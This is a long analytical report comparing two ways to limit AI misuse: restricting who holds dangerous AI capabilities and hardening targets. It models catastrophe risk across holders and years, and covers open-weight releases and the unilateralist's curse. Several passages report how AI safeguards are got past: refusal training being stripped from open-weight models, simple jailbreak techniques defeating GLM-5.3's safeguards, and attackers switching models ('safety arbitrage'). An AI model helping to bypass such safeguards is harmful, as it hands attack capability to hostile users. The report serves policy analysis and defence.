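# Limiting who holds dangerous AI or hardening targets against everyone who might hold it

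## The two options and where the line between them runs

Some AI models can find a flaw in a piece of software and write a working attack on it without human help. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing*, and gave access only to selected companies and to organisations that maintain important software. Five months later, Anthropic researchers found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). An ability that exists in one laboratory today may be on thousands of private computers next year, and some of their users will be careless or hostile.

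Governments and companies have two broad ways to limit the harm from AI misuse. They can try to keep dangerous AI in few hands, by controlling advanced chips, checking customers and holding models back from release. Or they can prepare likely targets for an attack, by repairing software, stockpiling vaccines and planning for recovery. Much of the disagreement over AI misuse is about how far to rely on each approach, and it gets confused because similar measures can belong to different approaches. For instance, customer checks at a cloud company limit who can get dangerous AI, while those at a company that sells DNA make it harder to build a biological weapon even for someone who already has the AI.

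### Holders, compute and weights

In this report, a dangerous capability is a fixed level of AI ability sufficient to help cause mass harm, for example by helping to build a working cyberattack or a pathogen. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates policies aimed at a set level of ability from policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time. A regulator concerned with the frontier can watch a handful of very large projects, but one worried that a novice could use AI to attack the US power grid has to consider every system past the set level, including old and cheap ones.

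A holder is a person, group, company or state that can in practice use a given dangerous capability. This includes someone who has no special permission but knows how to talk a chatbot out of its refusals, but not someone who has downloaded a model and owns no machine that can run it.

Whether someone holds an AI model depends largely on compute and weights. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes the chips, software and data centres in the term. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it produces. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but running a finished one is far cheaper. This makes the weights the thing to guard, because anyone who has them and enough compute has the model.

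Most leading developers keep their weights private. Customers send requests to the company's servers, and the company can watch for misuse, ban an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several advantages of open weights: users can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model to their own work and study its internals. But nobody can take the release back. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody else has saved.

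Weights can also get out by accident or theft. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. A closed model has few holders only as long as its developer's security is good enough.

### A long exposure

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A step risk comes from moving into a new state, and taking longer over the move doesn't generally make it worse. A state risk comes from staying in a state, and it builds up with time. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could.

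The same entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. That fits the fear that people will lose control of a new and very capable system when they first build it, but it fits badly when thousands of holders have a capability that any of them could misuse. Each year then carries some chance that one of them tries something catastrophic and succeeds, for as long as they hold the capability and the targets stay vulnerable. The months just after a release may well be the most dangerous, since defenders have had the least time to prepare. Still, a quiet first year is weak evidence of safety, and any measure that lowers the yearly chance stays useful for as long as it lasts.

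### What each option changes

That yearly chance depends on the number of holders, the attempt rate and the success chance. The attempt rate is how many times a year each holder tries, or blunders into, a catastrophic act. The success chance is the probability that one attempt causes the catastrophe, given the defences in place.

Restriction is any measure that keeps the number of holders of dangerous AI down or delays its growth. Hardening is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less damaging, whoever attempts it, so defenders don't need to know in advance who the attacker will be. For example, a hospital with backup power keeps its machines running whether a teenager or an intelligence service attacked the grid.

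Deterrence and policing belong to neither option, because they change the rate of attempted attacks. A long prison sentence for attacking a water system is meant to make fewer people try, but it doesn't reduce the number who are able to or make the system harder to break into. How well this works depends a good deal on who holds the AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do. Threats also work poorly against accidents, since people who cause a disaster by accident didn't expect to be punished for one.

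Road safety is a familiar example. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* reports that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones are hardening, because they made a crash less likely to kill no matter who was driving. Speed limits and drink-driving laws changed how often drivers did dangerous things. Driving licences restrict who may drive, though they evidently did not keep the number of drivers small.

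The categories overlap slightly. Good defences also lower the attempt rate, because some attackers won't try if they expect to fail. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment. It counts here as hardening, because the discouragement comes from the defences and would end if they were removed. An arrest, strictly speaking, removes one holder, since a would-be attacker in prison has little access to AI. But arrests count here as lowering the attempt rate, because the police found that person through a plan or a threat, and every other holder is still there.

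Other authors divide the field differently. Bernardi and colleagues contrast changes to AI capabilities and their spread with "adaptation", which covers both defences and punishment. Toner reports that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who favour strict nonproliferation, count safeguards inside a model as part of it, along with controls on chips and weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes societal resilience a separate pillar, alongside three on AI systems themselves.

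Resilience has a narrower meaning below, close to Bernardi and colleagues' definition. It is a society's standing capacity to harden itself, respond and recover as new capabilities appear. Repairing a program is an example of hardening, while resilience is the engineers, money and habits that will get the next one repaired.

### Hard cases

Refusal training and misuse filters are the first hard case for these definitions, but both are forms of restriction. Developers train most models to decline harmful requests, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, which are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Millions of people may then be able to use a model while only a few can get it to produce an attack. A customer whom the model refuses every time lacks the dangerous capability, just as a person without an account does. Refusing a request does not harden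 the target, which is as easy to break into as before, and the customer can still look for another model that will comply.

Different people can have access to different abilities of the same model. In October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks. These tiers have "reduced blocking classifiers", Anthropic's term for looser filters, so vetted testers can do more with the same model than the public can.

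Little of this still works once the weights are public. Filters work only while users reach the model through the developer, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however robust these are. Refusal training on such a model is still a weak form of restriction, because it keeps out people who lack the skill or patience to remove it, but everyone else who can run the model is a holder.

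Leaving dangerous material out of the training data holds up better because the model has less dangerous ability to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. This is also a form of restriction, and it can last after the model is released.

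Customer checks on cloud compute are easier to classify. Cloud companies rent out computing power, and a know-your-customer rule would require them to verify who is buying and for what, and to turn away anyone who wants to train or run a dangerous model. This is restriction, because it reduces the number of holders and does nothing to harden the targets. However, the rule binds only people who need to rent. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* objects that when a capable model runs on local hardware, nobody at a distant data centre can detect the misuse or enforce a safeguard.

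Screening DNA synthesis orders is a form of hardening, although it resembles restriction in that a seller turns certain people away. When a customer sends a genetic sequence to a company that makes physical DNA, the company compares it with known dangerous sequences and finds out who placed the order. A refusal leaves the buyer's AI as capable as before, but the attempt to cause harm fails because the buyer lacks the material. It would also fail for a buyer who had worked everything out from textbooks. Toner puts synthesis screening among her resilience measures, next to vaccines and protective equipment, and Bengio and colleagues list it in the same category.

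That verdict depends on defining a dangerous capability as a level of AI ability. Someone who defined it as the whole means of making a weapon, including materials, could consistently call DNA screening a restriction. Drawing the line around the AI is useful in practice because, as capable models get cheaper, checks on access to them catch fewer and fewer of the people they are meant to stop. DNA screening remains effective even then, unless the model also helps the buyer disguise the order or making DNA at home becomes easy.

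Software patches are a clear case of hardening. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed the flaw, and the attack now fails no matter who tries it, but only on machines whose owners have installed the fix.

Vaccines show why the definition of hardening covers an attack's damage as well as its chance of success. Vaccinating people before a pathogen is released may prevent it from spreading at all, while stockpiled doses given during an outbreak can only reduce the harm. Bernardi and colleagues would call the first a defence and the second a remedy. Both count as hardening here, since both work regardless of who released the pathogen or what AI they had. A factory that could produce a vaccine against an unforeseen pathogen would be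 part of a society's resilience.

Giving defenders early access to a model is hard to classify because it combines both options. Withholding the model from everyone else is restriction, while the chosen defenders' use of it is hardening if they fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic was accepting more holders, all of them vetted, in return for more repairs.

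Toner calls the time available for such repairs an adaptation buffer, the gap between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. It can be short. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Even a delay that short is restriction, and it leads to hardening only if somebody uses the time to make repairs.

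Over a period of years, many people, groups and states could come to hold a dangerous AI capability. During that period, does a society lower its total risk of catastrophe more by limiting how many hold it or by making attacks fail whoever attempts them? How does the answer depend on how fast the capability gets cheaper?

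## How risk adds up over many actors and many years

If a single holder has a probability P of causing a catastrophe in any one year, the probability that it does not is 1 − P. If E holders each have this probability and act independently, the probabilities multiply, so the probability of a year without a catastrophe is (1 − P)^E. Each further year multiplies the result by the same factor, so the probability of no catastrophe in y years is (1 − P)^(Ey).

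When P is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − P is very close to −P, so the survival probability simplifies to roughly e^(−EPy), where e is about 2.718. EP is the hazard rate, and EPy is the cumulative exposure, which is the hazard rate added up over the years. The survival probability falls to one half when the exposure reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, so the median time to catastrophe is about 0.7/(EP). The average time is longer, 1/(EP), because a lucky society can last for many times the median.

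Exposure is the number of holders multiplied by the number of years, so a thousand holders over ten years produce as much exposure as ten thousand holders over one year.

### Counting the people who could cause a plague

This way of thinking about risk has roots in a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950, which was why nobody had seen any sign of extraterrestrial life if intelligent life is common in the universe. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that other civilisations had destroyed themselves. Cooper argued that any society that can build rockets also has the computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual then uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

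How soon this happens depends on how many individuals could do it and how likely each one is to do it. If ten billion people each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year, the formula gives a thousand catastrophes a year, and the society would last about nine hours on average. For it to last 8,000 years on average, each person's yearly chance would have to be about one in 80 trillion. Most people have no idea how to make a deadly pathogen, so the realistic number of people who could do it must be much smaller.

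Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, published the formula in 2017. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) counts only people who know how to collapse civilisation. As a stand-in for their number, Sotos used the roughly 180,000 people who wrote at least five scientific papers with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword between 2008 and 2015.

The first two rows of the table use figures from the 2017 work, and the others use figures from the 2021 essay. The hazard rates and ten-year chances follow from the formula.

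| Holders (E) | Yearly chance each (P) | Hazard rate (EP) | Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Median time to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% a year | 1% | about 700 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% a year | 1% | about 700 years |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.3% a year | 3% | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3% a year | 26% | 23 years |
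| 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 18% a year | 83% | 3.8 years |

If a million actors hold dangerous AI instead of ten thousand, each must be a hundred times safer for society's total risk to stay the same.

These figures are illustrations, and both inputs are very uncertain. The keyword covers much ordinary laboratory work, and Sotos concedes that knowledge may not be enough without money for staff and equipment. If the project cost a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families could have paid for it in 2021. At ten billion the number was 228, and at fifty billion it was about two dozen. With P still at one in a million, the median time ranges from 251 years for the first group to about 29,000 years for the last. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for P but gives no data for it.

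### Splitting the hazard rate into three factors

Sotos's two numbers, E and P, are not enough to compare restriction with hardening, because both policies reduce E. E is the number of people able to end civilisation, so a biologist would no longer be counted if a vaccine defeated every pathogen they could make, just as they wouldn't be if they lost access to the necessary tools. P reflects only malice, mental illness and mistakes. These definitions make sense for studying how long civilisations last.

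Comparing the two options takes three factors:

hazard rate = number of holders × attempt rate × success chance

Here E counts everyone who has the dangerous AI capability, whether or not the defences would stop them. P becomes the rate at which each holder makes attempts times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose there are 10,000 holders, each makes an attempt once in a thousand years on average, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. That gives ten attempts a year and a hazard rate of 0.1%, the same as in the first row of the table. Restriction would lower the number of holders, and hardening would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds.

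People who model cyber risk multiply much the same factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two into one factor, the number of attacks per year. Damage doesn't need its own factor when a catastrophe is defined by a minimum amount of damage, because an attack that a defence keeps below that minimum counts as a failure.

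The product can also include a factor for access to AI. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use the AI freely, reasoning that determined people can still get around the safeguards on leading models. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. Anterola and colleagues already include one, multiplying the expected harm from AI by 1 if the public can use a model through its developer's servers, by less than 1 if only approved customers can, and possibly by more than 1 if the weights are public. These values are their own illustrative guesses, but the method allows the same calculation to include both a release decision and a defensive measure.

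No factor seems safe to ignore. Murray and colleagues built nine models of different cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by top intelligence services. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them, and no single factor explained all the increases. Attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The evidence is thin, though, because human experts supplied estimates for only one model. For the other eight, the researchers asked a language model to answer as a series of imaginary cybersecurity experts.

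### Halving any factor halves the exposure

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, multiply three probabilities: that a danger causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe becomes global, and that the global catastrophe kills everyone. They point out that halving any one of these halves the risk of extinction. Halving the number of holders, how often they try or their chance of success likewise halves the hazard rate. In the example with ten attempts a year, the rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the median time to catastrophe doubles from about 700 years to 1,400. Halving all three would cut the hazard rate to an eighth.

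The formula alone gives no reason to prefer restriction or hardening. The choice depends on the proportion by which each measure cuts its factor, how much that costs and how long the cut lasts. Keeping the capability from 1,000 people halves the risk if 2,000 would otherwise have it, but makes almost no difference if a million would. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking how many times one could halve each probability. They warn that a probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve, and that each layer of defence gets more expensive to improve once the cheap measures are in place. With a large enough budget, it is usually best to spend on all the layers.

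Halving the exposure nearly halves the chance of catastrophe when the exposure is small, but reduces it by much less in Sotos's worst case. In that case, 180,000 holders with a one-in-a-million chance each a year produce an exposure of 1.8 over ten years, and an 83% chance of catastrophe. Removing half of them lowers that chance to 59%.

A measure may also halve only part of a factor. In Anterola and colleagues' model, an attacker can enter a network either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method works half the time, independently of the other, the attacker gets in 75% of the time. Halving the success rate of one method lowers this only to about 63%, because the other still works half the time. Restriction has the same problem if people who lose access to one model can switch to another.

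The factors also affect one another, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave this out. Murray and colleagues note that better odds of success may attract more attackers, which would make hardening more effective. If halving the success chance also deters one attempt in five, the hazard rate falls by 60% rather than 50%. Restriction can be less effective if it shuts out people who would have used the AI to repair software. If halving the number of holders left enough flaws unrepaired to raise the success chance by a quarter, the hazard rate would fall by only about 38%.

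Official methods for ranking US infrastructure by terrorist risk have relied on a similar product. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) warned that the formula's limitations can undermine decisions about where to spend money on defence. One danger is multiplying averages when the factors are correlated. If the holders most eager to attack are also the most skilled, multiplying the average attempt rate by the average success chance will understate the risk.

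### When holders do not act independently

Real holders copy one another, join groups and use the same AI against the same software. But if each holder's own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe stays the same, this can bunch catastrophes together but can't raise the chance of at least one in a year above EP.

If 1,000 holders each have a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 9.5%. If they all belong to one sect and act together or not at all, the chance is 0.01%, although an attack would bring a thousand catastrophes at once. In the formula, E should therefore count separate decisions to attack, because a raw count of people or downloads exaggerates the risk when many of them act together.

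Imitation is different because it raises the attempt rate. If each attempt inspires half an attempt on average, and those attempts do the same, the total number of attempts doubles. The formula still gives an upper limit, but only if P includes the imitators. An estimate based on years without a famous attack to copy would be too low.

### When the hazard changes over time

E and P will probably change over decades, because cheaper AI adds holders and defences can get better or worse. To allow for this, the formula can add up each year's hazard rate instead of multiplying one rate by the number of years. The survival probability is then e to the minus that sum. The simple rule for the median no longer works, but halving one factor throughout the period still halves the sum.

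In the long run, a constant hazard rate, however small, makes a catastrophe certain, but a falling one may not. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year for the first decade and then halves every decade. The exposure is 0.1 in the first decade, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third, and the total never goes above 0.2, so the society has about an 82% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If the hazard rate stopped falling at 0.1% a year, catastrophe would again be certain eventually, though with a median wait of about 700 years from that point.

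Temporary measures are also easy to value this way. Halving the number of holders for five years halves exposure during those years but does not, by itself, reduce it in later years.

### When a society survives the first success

In Sotos's examples, the first successful attack collapses civilisation, so there is no second attack to consider. Many disasters that people call catastrophic are far smaller, and a country could go through several of them. Anterola and colleagues report that California and New York laws on advanced AI define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage.

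The exposure then becomes the expected number of catastrophes, while e^(−EPy) is still the chance of having none. With an exposure of 1.8, a society should expect nearly two catastrophes and has about a one-in-six chance of avoiding them all. The size of each catastrophe also matters, so both teams of cyber modellers estimate expected harm rather than the time to a first disaster. Murray and colleagues caution that rare, enormous losses may make up much of the expected harm, and that experts find such losses hard to estimate.

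A catastrophe can also be stopped from growing. If one in ten catastrophes became global and one in ten of those killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be a hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe. However, a disaster that a society survives may leave it weaker against the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the airport was so crowded that planes had to taxi along the take-off route. A large cyberattack or an epidemic may well raise the hazard rate for the following year.

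### Learning from failed attempts

The basic formula keeps the chance of success fixed, as if nobody learned from failed attacks. This matters more for some combinations of the three factors than for others, because some produce many more failures to learn from. Ten attempts a year with a one-in-10,000 chance of success produce the same hazard rate as one attempt a century with a one-in-ten chance, but they average 9,999 failures for every success rather than nine.

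Suppose defenders could cut the success chance by 1% of its current value after every failed attempt. In the first case, the total risk over all future time would be about 1%. In the second, it would remain close to 100%, because an attempt would probably succeed before defenders had enough failures to learn from. Lowering the success chance therefore has an advantage that the symmetry leaves out, since a society that relies on strong defences gets more warnings per catastrophe than one that relies on attacks being rare.

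The advantage depends on defenders learning faster than attackers, who can also study what went wrong. Murray and colleagues describe cybercrime as a contest in which both sides keep adapting, and they left new defences out of their models partly because attackers will probably adopt AI sooner than defenders. Defenders also have to find out about failures, but companies don't always disclose attacks because they fear for their reputations, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that blame gives people a reason to hide dangerous mistakes.

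### Long survival as evidence

The simplest check on a high estimate of P is that the catastrophe hasn't happened. Sotos's 180,000 authors had published their papers by the end of 2015. If that many people had each carried a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year since, it would have had only about a one-in-seven chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Civilisation's survival is modest evidence that fewer people were able to end it, or that each was less likely to, and counts somewhat against Sotos's view that one in a million is too low.

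Quiet years are stronger evidence of a low hazard rate as they accumulate. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the hazard rate is 10% a year or 0.1% a year. After one quiet year, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 48%. After twenty quiet years it is 12%, and after fifty it is below 1%. The societies that last are mostly those that started with a low hazard rate.

This also means putting an average hazard rate into the formula exaggerates the long-run risk. The two rates average about 5% a year, which would give an 8% chance of surviving fifty years. The correct figure is 48%, because survival is very likely if the lower rate is the true one.

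A few decades without a catastrophe cannot show that the annual risk is very low. Thirty such years are reasonable evidence against an annual risk above 10%, since a risk that high would have produced a catastrophe with about 95% probability. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year to the same standard would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The inference is also more reliable for disasters that would leave people alive to record them.

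The lack of contact from other civilisations is not a good reason to think that P is high. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, since even a 99% rate would do little. A constant hazard rate could be that reliable. If half the remaining civilisations destroyed themselves in each period of a fixed length, only about one in 10^24 would be left after 80 periods. But this requires almost every civilisation to fail to lower its hazard rate, however long it lasts. The paper also concludes that, given how little scientists know about the origins of life and intelligence, it is not at all unlikely that humans are alone in the observable universe.

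Past survival is also evidence only about the risk from the number of holders at the time. Suppose 100 laboratories have had a dangerous capability for thirty years without a catastrophe. That record suggests a hazard rate below 10% a year, or an annual risk below one in a thousand for each laboratory. If 10,000 people then gained the same capability, and each posed a risk just under that limit, we would expect almost ten catastrophes a year.

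## Why it matters which holders are kept out

Some holders are more dangerous than others. A hospital's software team and a gang that extorts money from hospitals may use the same AI model, but the gang is far more likely to cause a catastrophe with it. The formula can allow for this by giving each holder its own yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The hazard rate is then the sum of those chances, instead of one P multiplied by the number of holders. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2018) suggests a simple version, which adds up the hazard from several groups, each with its own E and P.

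Suppose there are 10,000 holders. Ten are hostile, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The other 9,990 are ordinary users with a one-in-a-million chance each, mostly through accidents. A new access check keeps out 99% of the ordinary users, many of whom don't bother to apply, but only half of the hostile ones, who are willing to lie.

| Group | Holders before | Holders after | Hazard rate before | Hazard rate after |
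|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 5 | 10% a year | 5% a year |
| Ordinary | 9,990 | about 100 | 1% a year | 0.01% a year |
| All | 10,000 | about 105 | 11% a year | 5% a year |

The check removes 99% of the holders but only about 54% of the hazard, because the people who get past it are, on average, more than forty times as dangerous as the original 10,000. The median time to catastrophe rises from about six years to about fourteen. An estimate that gave every holder the same average risk would have put it at about 600 years.

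A restriction's value depends on how much of the hazard it removes, not how many holders. Removing only the ten hostile users would cut the hazard rate by 91%, even though 99.9% of holders would remain. The rate would fall by just 9% if every ordinary user were removed and the hostile ones stayed.

These results depend on ordinary users being very safe. If each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing harm instead, the two groups would contribute about equally to the hazard, and the same check would remove about 74% of it. A crude check is therefore more useful against accidents than against malice.

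### How many holders are hostile, and what they can do

A few groups have clearly wanted to cause a catastrophe, though nobody has a reliable count of the people who would use AI to attempt one. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but killed nobody because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the city's subway and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had the intent and some trained scientists, but it lacked some of the skill it needed, which AI might supply.

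In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan expects AI to help small groups without experts do things that once took a large military organisation. Chan's examples include an attack on a bank or power company and step-by-step help with a biological weapon. These are scenarios, so they give little evidence of how often anyone will try.

The evidence about ability is better, at least for cyberattacks. AISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. It kept pace with a leading closed model from February as far as step 11, then stalled. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2. A hostile person with little training can now get much more help than a year ago, though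 a working attack on one program is still far from a catastrophe.

Hostile users also have the most reason to get around a restriction. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An attacker whom Claude refuses can therefore switch to GLM-5.3. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes that the United States and China agree on common limits for what models will do. In the example above, if all five hostile users the check blocked found another model, the check would remove only 9% of the hazard.

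### How unequal risks affect the chance of survival

Sotos argues that spreading P around the same average always lowers the chance of survival, and therefore that a model with a uniform P gives a civilisation's best case. This is true only for some kinds of spread.

For a given average risk, differences between holders lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If two holders each have a 50% chance of causing one, the chance of avoiding it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, because a product of terms with a fixed sum is largest when the terms are equal. The effect almost disappears when every holder's chance is small. For example, the society with ten hostile users has an 89.54% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89.58% if all 10,000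 holders had the average risk.

The claim is false when every holder has the same P and the spread reflects uncertainty about its value. In the earlier example with two possible hazard rates, averaging the rates before calculating survival gave an 8% chance of surviving fifty years, when the correct figure was 48%.

This is an example of Jensen's inequality. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height of several points is never less than the height of the curve at their average position. The survival formula, (1 − P)^(Ey), bends upwards in P whenever Ey is greater than 1. Sotos says that spread lowers survival because the exponent is positive, but when P is shared and the exponent is above 1, spread raises it. Much of the uncertainty about P is about how dangerous people are in general, so Sotos's median times are not a best case.

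Sotos also considers the limiting case of a person who learns how to end civilisation in order to do it, and so has P = 1. One term in the product is then zero, so civilisation has no chance of surviving the year. (The approximation that raises e to minus the sum is inaccurate here, since it would still give a chance of up to 37%.) A restriction that removed 9,999 of 10,000 holders would leave the chance of survival at zero if this person were the one left.

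Some people may be certain to attempt an attack, even though none is certain to succeed. It is difficult to keep such a person from getting dangerous AI, because they want it for the harm it can do and will keep looking for a way to get it. Hardening targets doesn't require anyone to find this person. If they try once a year against hardened targets and each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, they add only 0.01% a year to the hazard rate.

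### One release can make everyone a holder

Few organisations can make a leading AI model, so the number of holders depends on what those few decide. Once one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run that model, regardless of the other makers' checks.

Hardware still limits who can run a model even when its weights are public. GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 28 August 2026, but according to KIberblick, running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. Almost no home computers have that much, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could get machines that do.

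Suppose five developers each have a model with some dangerous capability, and each has a 10% chance per year of releasing the weights. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty developers it is 88%. Persuading one of the twenty never to release would lower this only to 86%, while halving the chance for all twenty would lower it to 64%. If instead four of the original five would never release and the fifth certainly will, the caution of the four doesn't prevent the release.

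Someone with good motives may still release a dangerous AI. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, one overly optimistic estimate is enough for it to happen, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

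In their model, the errors follow a bell curve. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

One historical example closely resembles the release of an AI model's weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They worked out the mechanism and published it, and nobody could make it secret again.

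### Whether developers decide independently

The figures of 41% and 88% depend on two assumptions that are not quite true: that no developer's decision affects another's, and that no common influence affects them all.

Governments can influence several developers at once. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that China's leaders want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them. Their decision would affect the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. In July 2026, Chinese authorities met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). If five developers all followed one government decision with a 10% chance of favouring release, the yearly chance of a release would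 be 10%, compared with 41% if each developer decided independently with the same 10% chance. If three followed the government and the other two decided for themselves, it would be 27%. But a government that favoured release could raise the chance for every developer at once.

Pressure from rivals could also make a developer more cautious about releasing weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed its weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such strong cyber skills. But competition could also push a developer to release sooner, before another company attracts the users. Later releases of equally capable models matter less, because the first has already created most of the new holders.

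A careful developer could also learn from the others' silence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that one person's decision to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, and that the others' restraint suggests they think publishing is harmful. Suppose fifteen developers are considering a harmful release, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. If each follows its own judgement, the chance that at least one releases is 99%. If each also considers what the others' silence would imply, a developer that favours release goes ahead only about 15% of the time, and the chance of a harmful release falls to about 43% by the post's formulas.

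That is a large improvement, but it assumes that the developers all want the same outcome and reason very carefully. Bostrom and colleagues think this kind of reasoning will often be impractical for real people. Companies also release models to win customers, so they have a reason to go ahead even when they suspect the public will be worse off.

Institutions may be more reliable. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the next year. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that negotiation and regulation often solve the problem without anyone having to reason perfectly. Armstrong expects these methods to work worst for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts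 future AI in all three categories.

Another objection is that acting alone often turns out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle of deferring to the group might not have made history better, since dissenters brought about much of what people now see as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. But it accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution. Many open-weight models are useful and fairly harmless, so any decision to withhold a model's weights has to be justified by what that model can do.

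### Defenders who are shut out and states that stay in

The 9,990 ordinary users in the example include people who maintain software, run hospital networks and look for security flaws. A check that turns them away removes the small risk that they cause an accident, but also the repairs they would have made. One repair can protect every user of a program, so its loss may affect far more people than the defender who lost access. If fewer repairs made each remaining attempt about 2.2 times as likely to succeed, the hazard rate would return to 11%, its level before the check. If all holders were equally dangerous, the chance of success would have to rise about 95-fold to offset the same cut in their number.

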